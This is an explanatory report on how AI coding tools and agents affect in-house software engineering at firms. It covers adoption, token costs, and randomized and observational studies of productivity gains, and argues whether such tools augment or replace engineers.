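# AI coding tools in firms with their own software engineers: augmentation and replacement

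## What the tools do, how engineering teams work, and what "augment" and "replace" mean

AI coding tools are products that use a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and code, to write, change or check software. Since 2022 firms have given them to their in-house engineers, the software engineers on their own payroll. In some of these firms the tools now write most of the code. People who agree on that still disagree about how it affects staffing. The same engineers may produce more software, or fewer engineers may produce the same amount. The outcome depends on how much of an engineer's work is writing code, what happens to the extra code, and how much software the firm wants.

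### How a change reaches the customer

At a larger firm, product managers and engineers usually decide together what to build before anyone writes code. Product managers are responsible for what the product should do, and engineers know what the existing code will allow. Once written, the code is reviewed, tested and released. Maintenance can then go on for decades, as engineers fix faults, replace ageing components and respond to system failures, including at night.

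Suppose an online retailer's site shows the wrong delivery date to customers who have saved two addresses. Someone describes the fault in an issue, an entry in the team's shared list of tasks, and the team discusses what the site should do instead. An engineer takes the issue, opens the code in an editor, finds the few files that compute delivery dates and changes perhaps forty lines. She works on a branch, a parallel version of the code where her edits cannot affect her colleagues' work. She records related edits together as a commit, with a short description. Commits are the basic units of version control, the system that keeps the code's history, and anyone on the team can undo one later.

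After two or three commits, she submits a pull request, which is a proposal to add her changes to the main code. Small programs called automated tests check whether the site still behaves as it should. In a step called code review, a colleague reads the change and asks whether it also works for gift orders. It does not, so she revises it. Once the colleague approves, she merges the pull request, which adds the forty lines to the main code. Customers still see the wrong date until the team puts out a release, which is a packaged version of the software with a number and a list of changes. The release will usually include many other repairs.

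*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting platform GitHub, treats this sequence as a hierarchy. Lines of code make up files, files make up commits, and commits make up pull requests, which feed projects and then releases. Each step up takes additional effort for review, coordination and design. Large firms often add steps that small public projects skip, such as a security check or a trial on a small share of customers.

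Any claim that engineers "produce more" therefore needs a unit. A team can double its lines of code and release nothing new. Researchers who study firms often count merged pull requests. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) do this for tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, but they caution that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. The retailer's forty-line repair counts as one merged pull request, and a rebuilt payment system might also count as one.

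### Three generations of tool

The first AI coding tool to spread widely was autocomplete, which suggests the next lines while the engineer types. GitHub opened Copilot, its autocomplete tool, to all developers on 21 June 2022 for ten dollars a month. Copilot could suggest a single line, a whole function or a test, and the engineer could accept the suggestion, edit it, or ignore it and keep typing. GitHub (2022) reported that Copilot was already writing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python, in files where developers had switched it on. Copilot helped only with the lowest step of the hierarchy, so the retailer's engineer would still have had to find the right files, know what the forty lines should do, and take the change through all the later steps.

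Chatbots arrived a few months later, with ChatGPT in November 2022. Engineers used them to explain unfamiliar code or track down errors, typically copying text back and forth between the chat window and the editor. By September 2023, Copilot and a rival editor, Cursor, included chat inside the editor.

Supervised agents followed in early 2025. The engineer describes a task in ordinary language, then watches and approves as the tool searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) introduced Claude Code as a limited preview on 24 February. The tool works from the command line, a text window for typing instructions to the computer. In Anthropic's early tests, it completed in a single pass some tasks that would normally take 45 minutes or more by hand. With such a tool, the retailer's engineer describes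 the fault and checks the proposed edits instead of typing the forty lines herself.

OpenAI released Codex, an autonomous coding agent, on 16 May 2025, and GitHub released one for Copilot three days later. An engineer can now assign the delivery-date issue to Copilot "just as you would another developer", in GitHub's phrase. The agent starts a virtual machine in the cloud, copies the code onto it, edits it, runs the tests and adds commits to a draft pull request. It then notifies the engineer, who can leave comments for it to act on. At launch, a Codex task usually took between 1 and 30 minutes, and an engineer could run several at once but could not correct one midway.

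Both companies left the checking to people. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) called it essential that users manually review all agent-written code before integrating or running it. GitHub went further and barred the person who requests a pull request from approving it. In a team that requires reviews, a second engineer must therefore still read a change that the first requested in one sentence.

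Supervised and autonomous agents are often the same product. Claude Code and Codex work either way, and in practice the two modes differ in the size of the task and how closely the engineer follows it. New generations of tools also don't displace earlier ones. When Microsoft rolled out command-line agents in early 2026, its engineers had already had code completion, chat and an agent in their editors for some time. Engineers also use agents for maintenance. OpenAI wrote in October 2026 that a fast mode of Codex had become its default for investigating failures.

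By late 2026, public models are rapidly improving at the skills needed for AI research and development, and those skills are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that more than one in ten Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. It also reports that the share of individual users who request at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during 2026. Results still vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run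 checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Replacing a task, a job or part of the headcount

A tool replaces a person, in the ordinary sense, when it does work that a firm would otherwise have paid someone to do. Replacement can happen at the level of a task, a job or a firm's headcount, and it can happen at one level without happening at the others.

A firm could have a team of ten engineers whose agents write nearly all the code. The engineers would decide what the agents should attempt, divide it into pieces, review the results, send some back for more work, and take the blame when the site goes down. If the firm still employed all ten, the tools would have replaced the task of typing code but no jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar arrangement among the company's own researchers, in which agents carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher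 a few days, while people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

Even for typing alone, the share of code that a tool writes is a poor measure of replacement. Suppose another team used to write 10,000 lines a month and now merges 50,000, of which agents write 45,000. Agents write 90% of the code, but they have taken over only half of the engineers' former typing, because the engineers still type 5,000 lines a month. The agents' other 40,000 lines may include both useful code and padding, but they are all extra code that the firm was not paying anyone to write before.

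A job consists of tasks and the responsibility for them. To replace a job, a tool has to take over so much of both that the firm no longer needs anyone in the post. Measurements of what agents can do are weaker evidence about replacement than they seem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its test tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and that its human completion times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An engineer who has been at the firm for six years knows why the delivery code looks the way it does and whom to ask before changing it. METR also found that agents do markedly worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automated tests score it.

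In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that extrapolation from benchmark scores implies the best models should complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for research work inside the company, which works out to about twelve minutes. The exact ratio deserves little weight because it compares a reconstructed benchmark figure with one company's records of research work. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to equate a long benchmark task with a day of somebody's job.

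Deciding what to build is even harder to test, because no program can grade the answer. The closest evidence is about a different kind of decision. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Headcount, the number of engineers a firm employs, can fall even if no agent can do any one engineer's job. If the tools save each engineer on the team of ten a fifth of the working week, after the time spent on checking, the same work takes only eight engineers' worth of time. When two engineers leave, the firm can decline to fill their posts and spread their work over the other eight.

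A tool can also replace work without reducing the firm's headcount. It might take over everything that one tester did, and the firm might spend the salary on a security engineer instead. Or it might do work that used to go to an outside supplier, in which case any job losses happen at the supplier. (A firm with no engineers of its own faces a different choice, because it would otherwise have had to buy the software or go without.) Firms also cut engineers for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a lost customer or a cancelled product, so a team that uses agents and has shrunk did not necessarily shrink because of them.

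### Why "augmentation" needs the same care

Augmentation means that a tool lets an engineer produce more while she remains part of the work. Demirer and colleagues make a narrower distinction, stage by stage, between a tool that amplifies the engineer's own effort and one that generates output for her to review. In everyday use, the word also suggests that people will not lose their jobs to the tool.

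That does not follow. The eight remaining engineers do the work that ten did before, so each completes 25% more. The tools have augmented all eight, and the firm employs two fewer engineers. A manager who says AI makes the engineers more productive and a former colleague who says AI eliminated two jobs are both right about the same team.

If the firm had had a long list of features it wanted but could not get to, it might have used the same saving to keep all ten engineers and get 25% more finished work. It might even have hired an eleventh, since each engineer now delivered more for the same salary. The tool and the time saved are the same in all these cases, so the outcome depends on how much more software the firm wants once software becomes cheaper to make.

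AI coding tools can also shift work from one person to another without removing it. At Superhuman, an email company that tried Codex before its release, product managers began making small code changes themselves and asked engineers only to review them. Whether this reduces or adds to the engineers' work depends on how many such changes they have to review.

Buying a coding tool can affect a firm's headcount through a series of steps. The firm gives its engineers access to the tool, and some of them use it and produce more code. Part of that code passes review and testing and becomes released software. The firm then decides how many engineers to employ by comparing the amount of software it wants with what each engineer can now deliver. The gain can shrink at any step, for example if licences go unused or a pull request waits a week for review.

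## How large firms introduce the tools and which engineers use them

At a large firm, the security and legal departments usually have to approve an AI coding tool before engineers can use it on the company's code. Most of these tools run on the supplier's computers, so using one means sending code outside the firm. The departments want to know whether the supplier will keep that code or train models on it, who owns what the tool writes, and who pays if the output copies someone else's program. Agents run commands as well as write text, so the departments also want to know what an agent could access. An online retailer, for example, would want to be sure that an agent fixing a bug in its delivery dates could not also read its customers' addresses.

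Many people who use the tools share these worries. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* reports on a survey that the question-and-answer site for programmers ran in late April 2026. In it, 44% of respondents strongly agreed that security was a barrier to using agents at work, down from 56% in the site's 2025 survey. The share who said the same of accuracy fell from 57% to 47%.

Approval tends to take longest where regulators or customer contracts restrict what a firm may do with its data. In the same survey, 55% of respondents in fintech (mostly young companies that sell financial services through software) used agents daily, compared with 31% in banking. Slower approval at banks could explain part of the gap. But the survey's 1,100 respondents were spread across at least thirteen industries, so each group is small.

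Some engineers use AI tools without waiting for their firm's approval. DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, sees from usage records that 95% of developers at its client firms use AI tools. In DX's podcast *AI in engineering*, Justin Reock of DX said that the other 5% were also merging AI-written code, perhaps from tools outside their firm's licence. A firm that is slow to approve tools may therefore end up with AI-written code anyway, and know less about where it came from.

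### Pilots, licences and wide access

Once the lawyers and security staff agree, a few teams usually try the tool in a pilot. The firm has to choose the teams, the code they may use it on, and the result that would justify paying for more. A pilot with volunteers will often go better than the rollout that follows, because volunteers tend to like new tools.

Next the firm decides how many licences to buy, from whom, and for which engineers. Large firms pay less per developer because they can negotiate volume discounts, according to DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026).

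Murphy-Hill and colleagues describe how Microsoft went through these steps twice in a few months. Its engineers first got Copilot CLI, a command-line agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, through a preview programme, and GitHub released it generally on 25 February 2026. Claude Code came from an outside supplier, and from late 2025 a managed programme gave it only to particular divisions and individuals, who changed over time. Shortly after 29 April, Microsoft told most of its engineers that their Claude Code licences would end in about a month and that they should move to Copilot CLI. Claude Code use at Microsoft would therefore fall steeply that summer even if every engineer had wanted to keep it.

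Even when a firm makes licences widely available, some engineers who have one never open the tool. The job-search company Indeed raised adoption from 25% to 97% with a self-paced course, which managers encouraged engineers to finish. The company set a suggested target for the training but never required anyone to use AI, Michael Redding of Indeed told DX. He expected engineers who liked the tools during the course to keep using them without being told to.

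### How many engineers use the tools

The best usage figures for 2026 come from Stack Overflow, DX, JetBrains and McKinsey, which each did their own research. JetBrains sells code editors and AI coding tools, and McKinsey is a consultancy that advises firms on adopting AI. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* covers individual developers. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, asked McKinsey's respondents about their organisations.

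| Source | Sample | What it asked or recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 1,100 developers and other professionals, late April 2026 | "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?" | 37% daily, up from 14% in 2025 |
| JetBrains | Over 15,000 professional developers, May–July 2026 | Percentage of last month's work code "fully generated by AI agents" | About 47% on average |
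| DX | Developers at more than 500 client organisations, April–June 2026 | Usage records, and the share of code that AI wrote | Over 90% use AI tools; AI wrote 52.7% of code |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels, May–June 2026 | How far the organisation has got with software coding agents | About 20% scaling them; 31% at firms with $1 billion or more in revenue |

The results run from about 20% to over 90% mainly because they measure different things. DX counts developers who use any AI tool, including autocomplete. Stack Overflow's 37% counts only daily users of agents. Another 22% used agents less often and 16% used other AI tools, so at least three-quarters used AI of some kind. Stack Overflow also surveyed students and academic researchers, who have no employer pressing them to adopt a tool. DX's clients are firms that already pay to measure their engineers, and DX acknowledges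 that its results may not hold for all engineering organisations.

The rise in daily use of agents in Stack Overflow's surveys, from 14% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, is too large to be sampling noise, but the two samples may not be alike. The 2025 survey was an annual one with more than 49,000 respondents, and the 2026 survey was much smaller. The share of respondents who said they used no AI tools also rose, from 14% to 21%. Some people may have given up the tools, but it seems at least as likely that a different mix of people answered. The increase in daily use is real, but its exact size is uncertain.

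JetBrains and DX report closer figures, 47% and 52.7% of code, though JetBrains relied on developers' estimates. Because developers chose from bands such as 21–40% and JetBrains used the middle of each band, its three averages (47% by agents, 38% with some AI assistance, 27% by hand) add up to 112%. Scaling them down to total 100% lowers the agents' share to about 42%.

Averages also hide large differences in how much developers use agents. In JetBrains' survey, about 22% of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code, while a similar share still wrote about three-quarters of theirs by hand. The share above 80% was 32–35% in China, Japan and South Korea, compared with around 16% in Europe and the UK. Use also varied by programming language. Developers who worked mainly in C or C++, which are common in operating systems and devices, wrote 38% of their code by hand.

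DX recorded a rise in AI's share of code from 24% at the end of 2025 to 34% and then 52% in the next two quarters, so figures from early 2026 were out of date by the summer.

McKinsey's percentages are lower because they describe organisations, and "scaling" means that an organisation has moved beyond experiments and pilots. Few of the respondents were engineers reporting on their own work. Of the 1,490 who described their own use of AI, 654 held C-level posts such as chief executive. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that the sample covered 97 countries and every industry, and that 36% of respondents worked at firms with revenue above $1 billion.

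If exactly 20% of all organisations are scaling coding agents, roughly 14% of smaller ones are, less than half the share at large ones. For AI agents in general, the gap widened over a year as the share rose from 27% to 40% at large organisations and stayed at 22% at smaller ones.

Large firms' lead in the survey looks odd given how slowly they approve tools. One explanation is that a security review costs about the same whether ten engineers or ten thousand will use the tool, so a large firm has more reason to complete one. Another is that the survey covers all industries, and many of the small organisations in it employ few or no software engineers. A start-up with six engineers may also have used agents from the first day without calling it scaling. Large firms are probably ahead in formal rollout, but the survey is weak evidence that their engineers use the tools more than engineers at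 small software companies do.

### Which Microsoft engineers started and which continued

Surveys rarely show why one engineer takes up a tool and another doesn't. Murphy-Hill and colleagues could study this at Microsoft because they had personnel records as well as usage logs. They had a roster of every engineer who could have adopted Copilot CLI, including those who never opened it. Researchers who work from public code have to look for traces a tool leaves, and they can mistake someone who hides those traces for a non-user.

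The researchers began with all employees whose job title was software engineer. They removed two large divisions with broad access to Claude Code, and anyone else who had ever held a Claude Code licence, since those engineers faced a different choice. They also removed people who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January 2026, then followed the rest until 29 April.

Their model of first use works week by week. An engineer who first opens the tool in the fifth week contributes five records, four marked 0 and one marked 1, and then drops out of the count. The model estimates the chance of a 1 in any given week:

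$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a_{\text{week}}+b_{\text{division}}+c\cdot\text{background}+d\cdot\text{exposure}$$

$p$ is the chance that an engineer who has not yet used the tool opens it that week. The term $a_{\text{week}}$ accounts for anything that affected everyone that week, such as a holiday, and $b_{\text{division}}$ for differences between divisions. "Background" is what the team knew about the engineer beforehand: career stage, years at Microsoft, pull requests per week, and use of the older Copilot inside the code editor. "Exposure" is how many of the engineer's colleagues had used the tool in the previous 14 days. The model estimates the weights $c$ and $d$, one for each item.

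The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an engineer whose colleagues don't use the tool has a 5% chance of trying it in a given week, raising her odds by 216%, the largest effect in the study, would raise that chance to about 14%.

A second model covers engineers who had started using the tool. An engineer counts as retained if she used it on at least 5 of the 14 days beginning with her first use, or about half of her working days in that period. The team also ran this model with thresholds of 3 and 7 days.

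| Comparison | Odds of first use | Odds of being retained |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of colleagues under the same second-level manager used the tool, against none | 216% higher | 66% higher |
| Direct manager used it, against a manager who did not | 82% higher | 22% higher |
| At least a quarter of regular code-review partners used it, against none | 54% higher | Also higher |
| 60 or more days of Copilot in the editor over the previous 13 weeks, against none | 83% higher | 12–15% lower |
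| Two or more pull requests a week before the rollout, against none | 34% higher | 31% higher |
| One grade above mid-level, against mid-level | About 22% higher | No clear difference |
| First year at Microsoft, against 5–15 years | 11% higher | No clear difference |

Colleagues' use of the tools is a much better predictor of whether an engineer starts using them than rank or length of service. The two most junior grades had 13–14% lower odds of starting than mid-level engineers. Managers did not differ detectably from mid-level engineers, and length of service made no difference after the first year.

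Engineers who had used Copilot heavily in their editors were quick to try the new tool but somewhat less likely to keep using it. They had a familiar tool to go back to. The number of a firm's keenest AI users who try a tool at first is therefore a poor guide to how many people will be using it a month later.

The large effect of colleagues is harder to interpret. An engineer may start because she sees a colleague finish a tedious job in ten minutes. But engineers who enjoy new tools may also end up on the same teams, or the teams may work on code that suits an agent. A second-level manager might also have told everyone to try it. Controlling for division would not remove that effect, because a division contains many such managers. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate peer influence from the tendency of similar people to cluster. They still advise firms to make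 colleagues' use visible, which would help only if influence is part of the effect. A firm could test this by giving early access to randomly chosen teams and checking whether neighbouring teams then start using the tool.

The modest lead of senior engineers fits other evidence. JetBrains found that about a quarter of senior developers had agents write over 80% of their code, a larger share than among juniors. In Stack Overflow's survey, 52% of software architects used agents daily, against 40% of developers. One Microsoft engineer thought the tools suited experienced people who can break work into small pieces and judge the result. Another, at principal level, often needed five to ten prompts to clarify an assignment, and each round took 10–15 minutes. This was still useful because the engineer could review other people's code or attend a meeting in the meantime.

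### From usage targets to spending limits

For much of 2025 and early 2026, firms wanted employees to use AI more, almost regardless of what they used it for. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation". Some firms considered AI use in performance reviews. At Meta, an employee built a dashboard that ranked colleagues by the number of tokens they used.

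Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, which suppliers charge for by the million. A subscription to an early autocomplete tool cost the same however much an engineer typed. An agent uses more tokens each time it rereads files, runs tests and tries again. GitHub announced in 2026 that Copilot subscribers would pay for usage on top of the subscription. Token prices have fallen, but the number of tokens that firms use has risen faster, according to Michael Chui of McKinsey. Long-winded code adds to the bill because agents have to read it again on every later task.

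The highest-ranked user on Meta's dashboard averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days. At $5 per million tokens, that would have cost more than $1.4 million, according to a Fortune calculation that Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites an Axios report that one unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Anthropic's Claude in a month because it had set no limits.

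Typical bills are far smaller but growing quickly. The median organisation in DX's data spent about $1,500 on AI in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly $44,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The first figure would have paid for only 50 subscriptions for the quarter at Copilot's original price of $10 a month, so DX's early records may have left out some spending.

Rewarding token use also gives engineers a reason to waste tokens. Amazon had an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank, and employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb it. Amazon closed it in May 2026. Lütke complained in September that some Shopify staff were producing "slop grenades", AI-written emails and code that leave colleagues with more to check.

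On 27 October, Amazon published new guidance for its engineers. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) called token counts, adoption rates and numbers of code changes deeply flawed measures because they are disconnected from what matters to customers and the business. He warned that turning them into targets could raise costs and make the software more complicated. He also wrote that engineers whose work does not benefit from current AI tools should document why and tell their managers, and that this is not a failing.

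Kobie (2026), in *Our most prolific engineers*, summed this up as telling engineers that not every task needs AI. But in the same memo, Terkowitz told anyone who had not yet brought AI into their daily work to do so as soon as possible. Amazon also kept its usage figures, which Terkowitz said still correlate well with the output that matters. He suggested that managers find out why the lightest users on their teams hold back and whether the heaviest users' output has grown along with their bills.

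That second check matters because token use and output can be correlated even if using more tokens doesn't raise output. Productive engineers may use more tokens simply because they take on more work, in which case pushing others to use more would raise costs but add little output. McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot* also found that high adoption, coaching and AI goals in performance reviews tend to bring little benefit unless the firm redesigns how its teams work.

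Some firms have moved from setting targets for AI use to limiting it. In McKinsey's survey, one respondent in five said that operating costs had led their organisation to restrict its use of AI, and about one in ten said this of coding agents specifically. The limits mostly affect heavy users. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the 92 respondents who credited AI with significant value and at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit reported cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as everyone else. Even so, 60% of all respondents expected their organisation to spend more on AI in the coming year.

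### When a tool pays for itself

Most of these bills are small beside the cost of an engineer. Suppose an engineer costs her firm $200,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, and her AI tools cost $6,000. If her work is worth what the firm pays for it, the tools pay for themselves once they raise her output by

$$\frac{\$6{,}000}{\$200{,}000}=3\%.$$

In a 40-hour week, 3% is 72 minutes of work. Microsoft engineers who adopted the command-line agents later merged far more than 3% extra pull requests. This helps explain why firms buy the tools despite weak evidence about their value.

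This calculation assumes that the engineer's extra output is worth as much as the rest. If she was already working on the most valuable features, the next ones on the list might be worth half as much, and she would need 6% more output to cover the cost. If checking her additional code took another $2,000 of colleagues' time a year, the original 3% would become 4%. The size of the bill matters most, since with $60,000 of tokens a year she would have to produce 30% more.

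For a firm with 100 such engineers, the tools cost $600,000 a year, as much as employing three engineers. Whether the firm recovers that money by producing more software or by employing three fewer engineers depends on how much more software it wants.

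## How much more each engineer produces

Whether the tools are worth their cost depends on how much more each engineer produces, and estimates of that gain vary widely. In one trial, developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. In a survey, the typical user reported working three times as fast. Differences in tools and jobs explain part of this range, but much of it comes from how researchers measured the gain.

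### Why output is hard to measure

Engineers are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, though asking them is the easiest way to measure it. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median answer was that AI had tripled their speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, timed open-source developers working with and without AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time per task by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it. Economists who forecast the result had predicted a 39% saving, and machine-learning experts 38%.

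The trial ran from February to June 2025. People in METR's survey later estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. They may have been right, since they were different people from the trial's participants and did different work. Still, the trial is a good reason to distrust large gains estimated only from memory.

Counting output avoids the memory problem, but AI can change what a unit of output contains. For example, an engineer can split one change into three pull requests. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents have still more than doubled a researcher's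 output, but others at METR disagree.

Engineers who use a tool may have differed from those who don't before they started using it, so comparing the two groups has the same weakness as a pilot with volunteers. The standard remedy is to choose at random who gets access.

### Random access to autocomplete at three firms

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three experiments of this kind from 2022 and 2023. Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer each gave GitHub Copilot to randomly chosen developers before the others. Copilot was then only an autocomplete tool, so the results apply to a product that agents have since overtaken.

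In an eight-month experiment, Microsoft gave about half of 1,746 developers access to an AI coding tool. Accenture gave access and a training session to 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia in a five-month experiment. The manufacturer invited all 3,054 of its developers to use the tool, team by team in random order, within about six weeks. After exclusions, 4,867 developers remained across the three firms.

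Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5%. Comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't would therefore understate what the tool did for its users.

A simple calculation corrects for this. Suppose a firm offers a tool to a random half of its engineers. In that half, 60% use it, while 20% of the other half get hold of it anyway. The offered half then produces more than the other half, by an amount equal to 8% of what engineers produced before the experiment. Random selection makes the two halves similar in skill and workload, so the likely cause of the gap is the additional use, which involves only 40 engineers in every hundred:

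$$\text{effect per user}=\frac{8\%}{60\%-20\%}=\frac{8\%}{0.4}=20\%.$$

To check this, suppose each engineer used to merge 10 pull requests a month, and those who use the tool now merge 12. A hundred engineers in the half offered the tool merge 60 × 12 + 40 × 10 = 1,120, and a hundred in the other half merge 20 × 12 + 80 × 10 = 1,040. The difference of 80 is 8% of the 1,000 that a hundred engineers merged before.

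The 20% figure applies to engineers who use the tool because they were offered it. Those who would have used it anyway, or who would never use it, might gain more or less. The calculation also assumes that the offer affects output only through use of the tool, which would be wrong if, for example, a training session included in the offer taught engineers something else useful.

Dividing by 0.4 also makes random error two and a half times as large. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers with access completed 3.9% more pull requests than those without it, which Cui and colleagues convert to a 22% increase per user. Those figures imply that use in the two groups differed by only about 18 percentage points on average, so the conversion made the error almost six times as large. For their main estimates, they therefore gave more weight to weeks when the difference in use was greatest.

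| Firm | Extra pull requests per user | Standard error | Weight in the combined figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.4% | 12.9 | 64% |
| Accenture | 17.9% | 18.7 | 30% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 54.0% | 42.6 | 6% |
| Combined | 26.08% | 10.3 | 100% |

The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. Cui and colleagues weighted each firm's estimate $b$ by one over the square of its standard error $s$:

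$$b_{\text{combined}}=\frac{\sum b/s^2}{\sum 1/s^2}=26.08\%.$$

The manufacturer employed 62% of the developers but accounts for only 6% of the weight, because access differed between its teams for only a few weeks. The figure of 4,867 developers therefore makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. The standard error of 10.3 percentage points gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%, which is the range of gains reasonably compatible with the data. At Microsoft, where developers had averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, the estimated gain is about one extra pull request a month.

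Accenture began another experiment but abandoned it after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. Including its incomplete data lowers the combined gain to 21%.

Other counts also leave some doubt about how much useful work the developers added. They ran 38% more builds, which turn code into a runnable program, but some of those may have been trial and error. At Accenture, the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. At Microsoft, that share did not clearly fall, and reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests.

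Cui and colleagues also estimated the gain by comparing developers' output before and after they started using Copilot, without relying on the random assignment. This method gave a gain of 7.6% at Microsoft, compared with 27.4% using random assignment, and 52.7% at Accenture, compared with 17.9%. The estimates from random assignment are too noisy to show how much of each difference is bias, but comparisons based on who chose to use a tool can evidently overstate or understate the gain.

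*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that Google ran in the summer of 2024. The company asked 96 of its engineers to add the same logging service to code they had not seen before. Engineers with three AI features, including autocomplete, took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for the others. After adjusting for seniority and hours spent coding, the researchers estimated that the AI features reduced the time by about 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more.

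### Command-line agents at Microsoft in 2026

Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the gain Murphy-Hill and colleagues measured for command-line agents is in addition to any gain from the older tools.

The researchers studied engineers who used Claude Code or Copilot CLI in the week of 5–11 January 2026 and had merged at least two pull requests in a recent four-week period. To estimate what these engineers would have merged without the tools, the researchers sampled colleagues who wrote pull requests but never used either tool, split them at random into ten groups, and calculated each group's daily average. They then fitted a statistical model to the 461 days before the rollout to see how the adopters' output had moved with that of the ten groups.

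The model used the ten groups' output to predict the adopters' output for the 115 days from 5 January. The adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a fall small enough to be due to chance. In an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects, the gain had disappeared by the third month.

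Comparing adopters with their colleagues removes the effect of holidays, company deadlines and anything else that affected both groups. But Microsoft did not choose the adopters at random, and people who start in the first week are probably keener than most. To check for a difference unrelated to the agents, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025. This placebo test should have found no gain, and its estimate was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%.

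That makes it unlikely that the adopters had been steadily pulling ahead before the rollout, but it doesn't rule out a change that began in January. For example, an engineer who started a large coding project after the holidays would have had more code to merge and more reason to try an agent.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared different weeks for the same engineer. In weeks when engineers used an agent on three days, they merged 15% more pull requests than in their own weeks without one. In weeks when they used one on five or more days, they merged 50% more. This comparison controls for fixed differences between people, such as skill, but not for differences between weeks. An engineer who spends Monday and Tuesday in planning meetings has less time both to use an agent and to finish code. The researchers therefore describe the pattern as an association.

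All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, including Copilot CLI. They disclose this and say they were under no explicit pressure. Their employer matters most for the comparison between Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Copilot CLI was associated with a 25% gain in the weeks people used it, and Claude Code with an 11% gain. Claude Code had been given to selected divisions and individuals, so the kind of work they did may explain some of the difference.

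### METR's timed tasks

In a METR study, Becker and colleagues measured time instead of pull requests. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one with equal probability. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, most developers used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to work without AI.

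The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so padding the code or splitting up a pull request could not make AI look better. The result is the percentage change in the time per task:

$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}}-1.$$

A positive $S$ means tasks took longer. The trial found an $S$ of +19%, with an interval from +2% to +39%. At that rate, an engineer would finish 16% fewer tasks in the same hours (1/1.19 = 0.84).

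The researchers examined 143 hours of screen recordings and 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, and found evidence that five had contributed to it. Many of these were specific to developers and projects of this kind, so the result does not show that early-2025 tools slowed down engineers in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that if trials of AI coding tools vary as much as medical and economic trials do, repeats of this one could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more.

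METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they completed more than 800 tasks, and the estimates of $S$ changed sign. For the returning developers $S$ was −18%, meaning 18% less time, with an interval from −38% to +9%. For the new recruits it was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. At these rates, the two groups would finish about 22% and 4% more tasks in the same hours.

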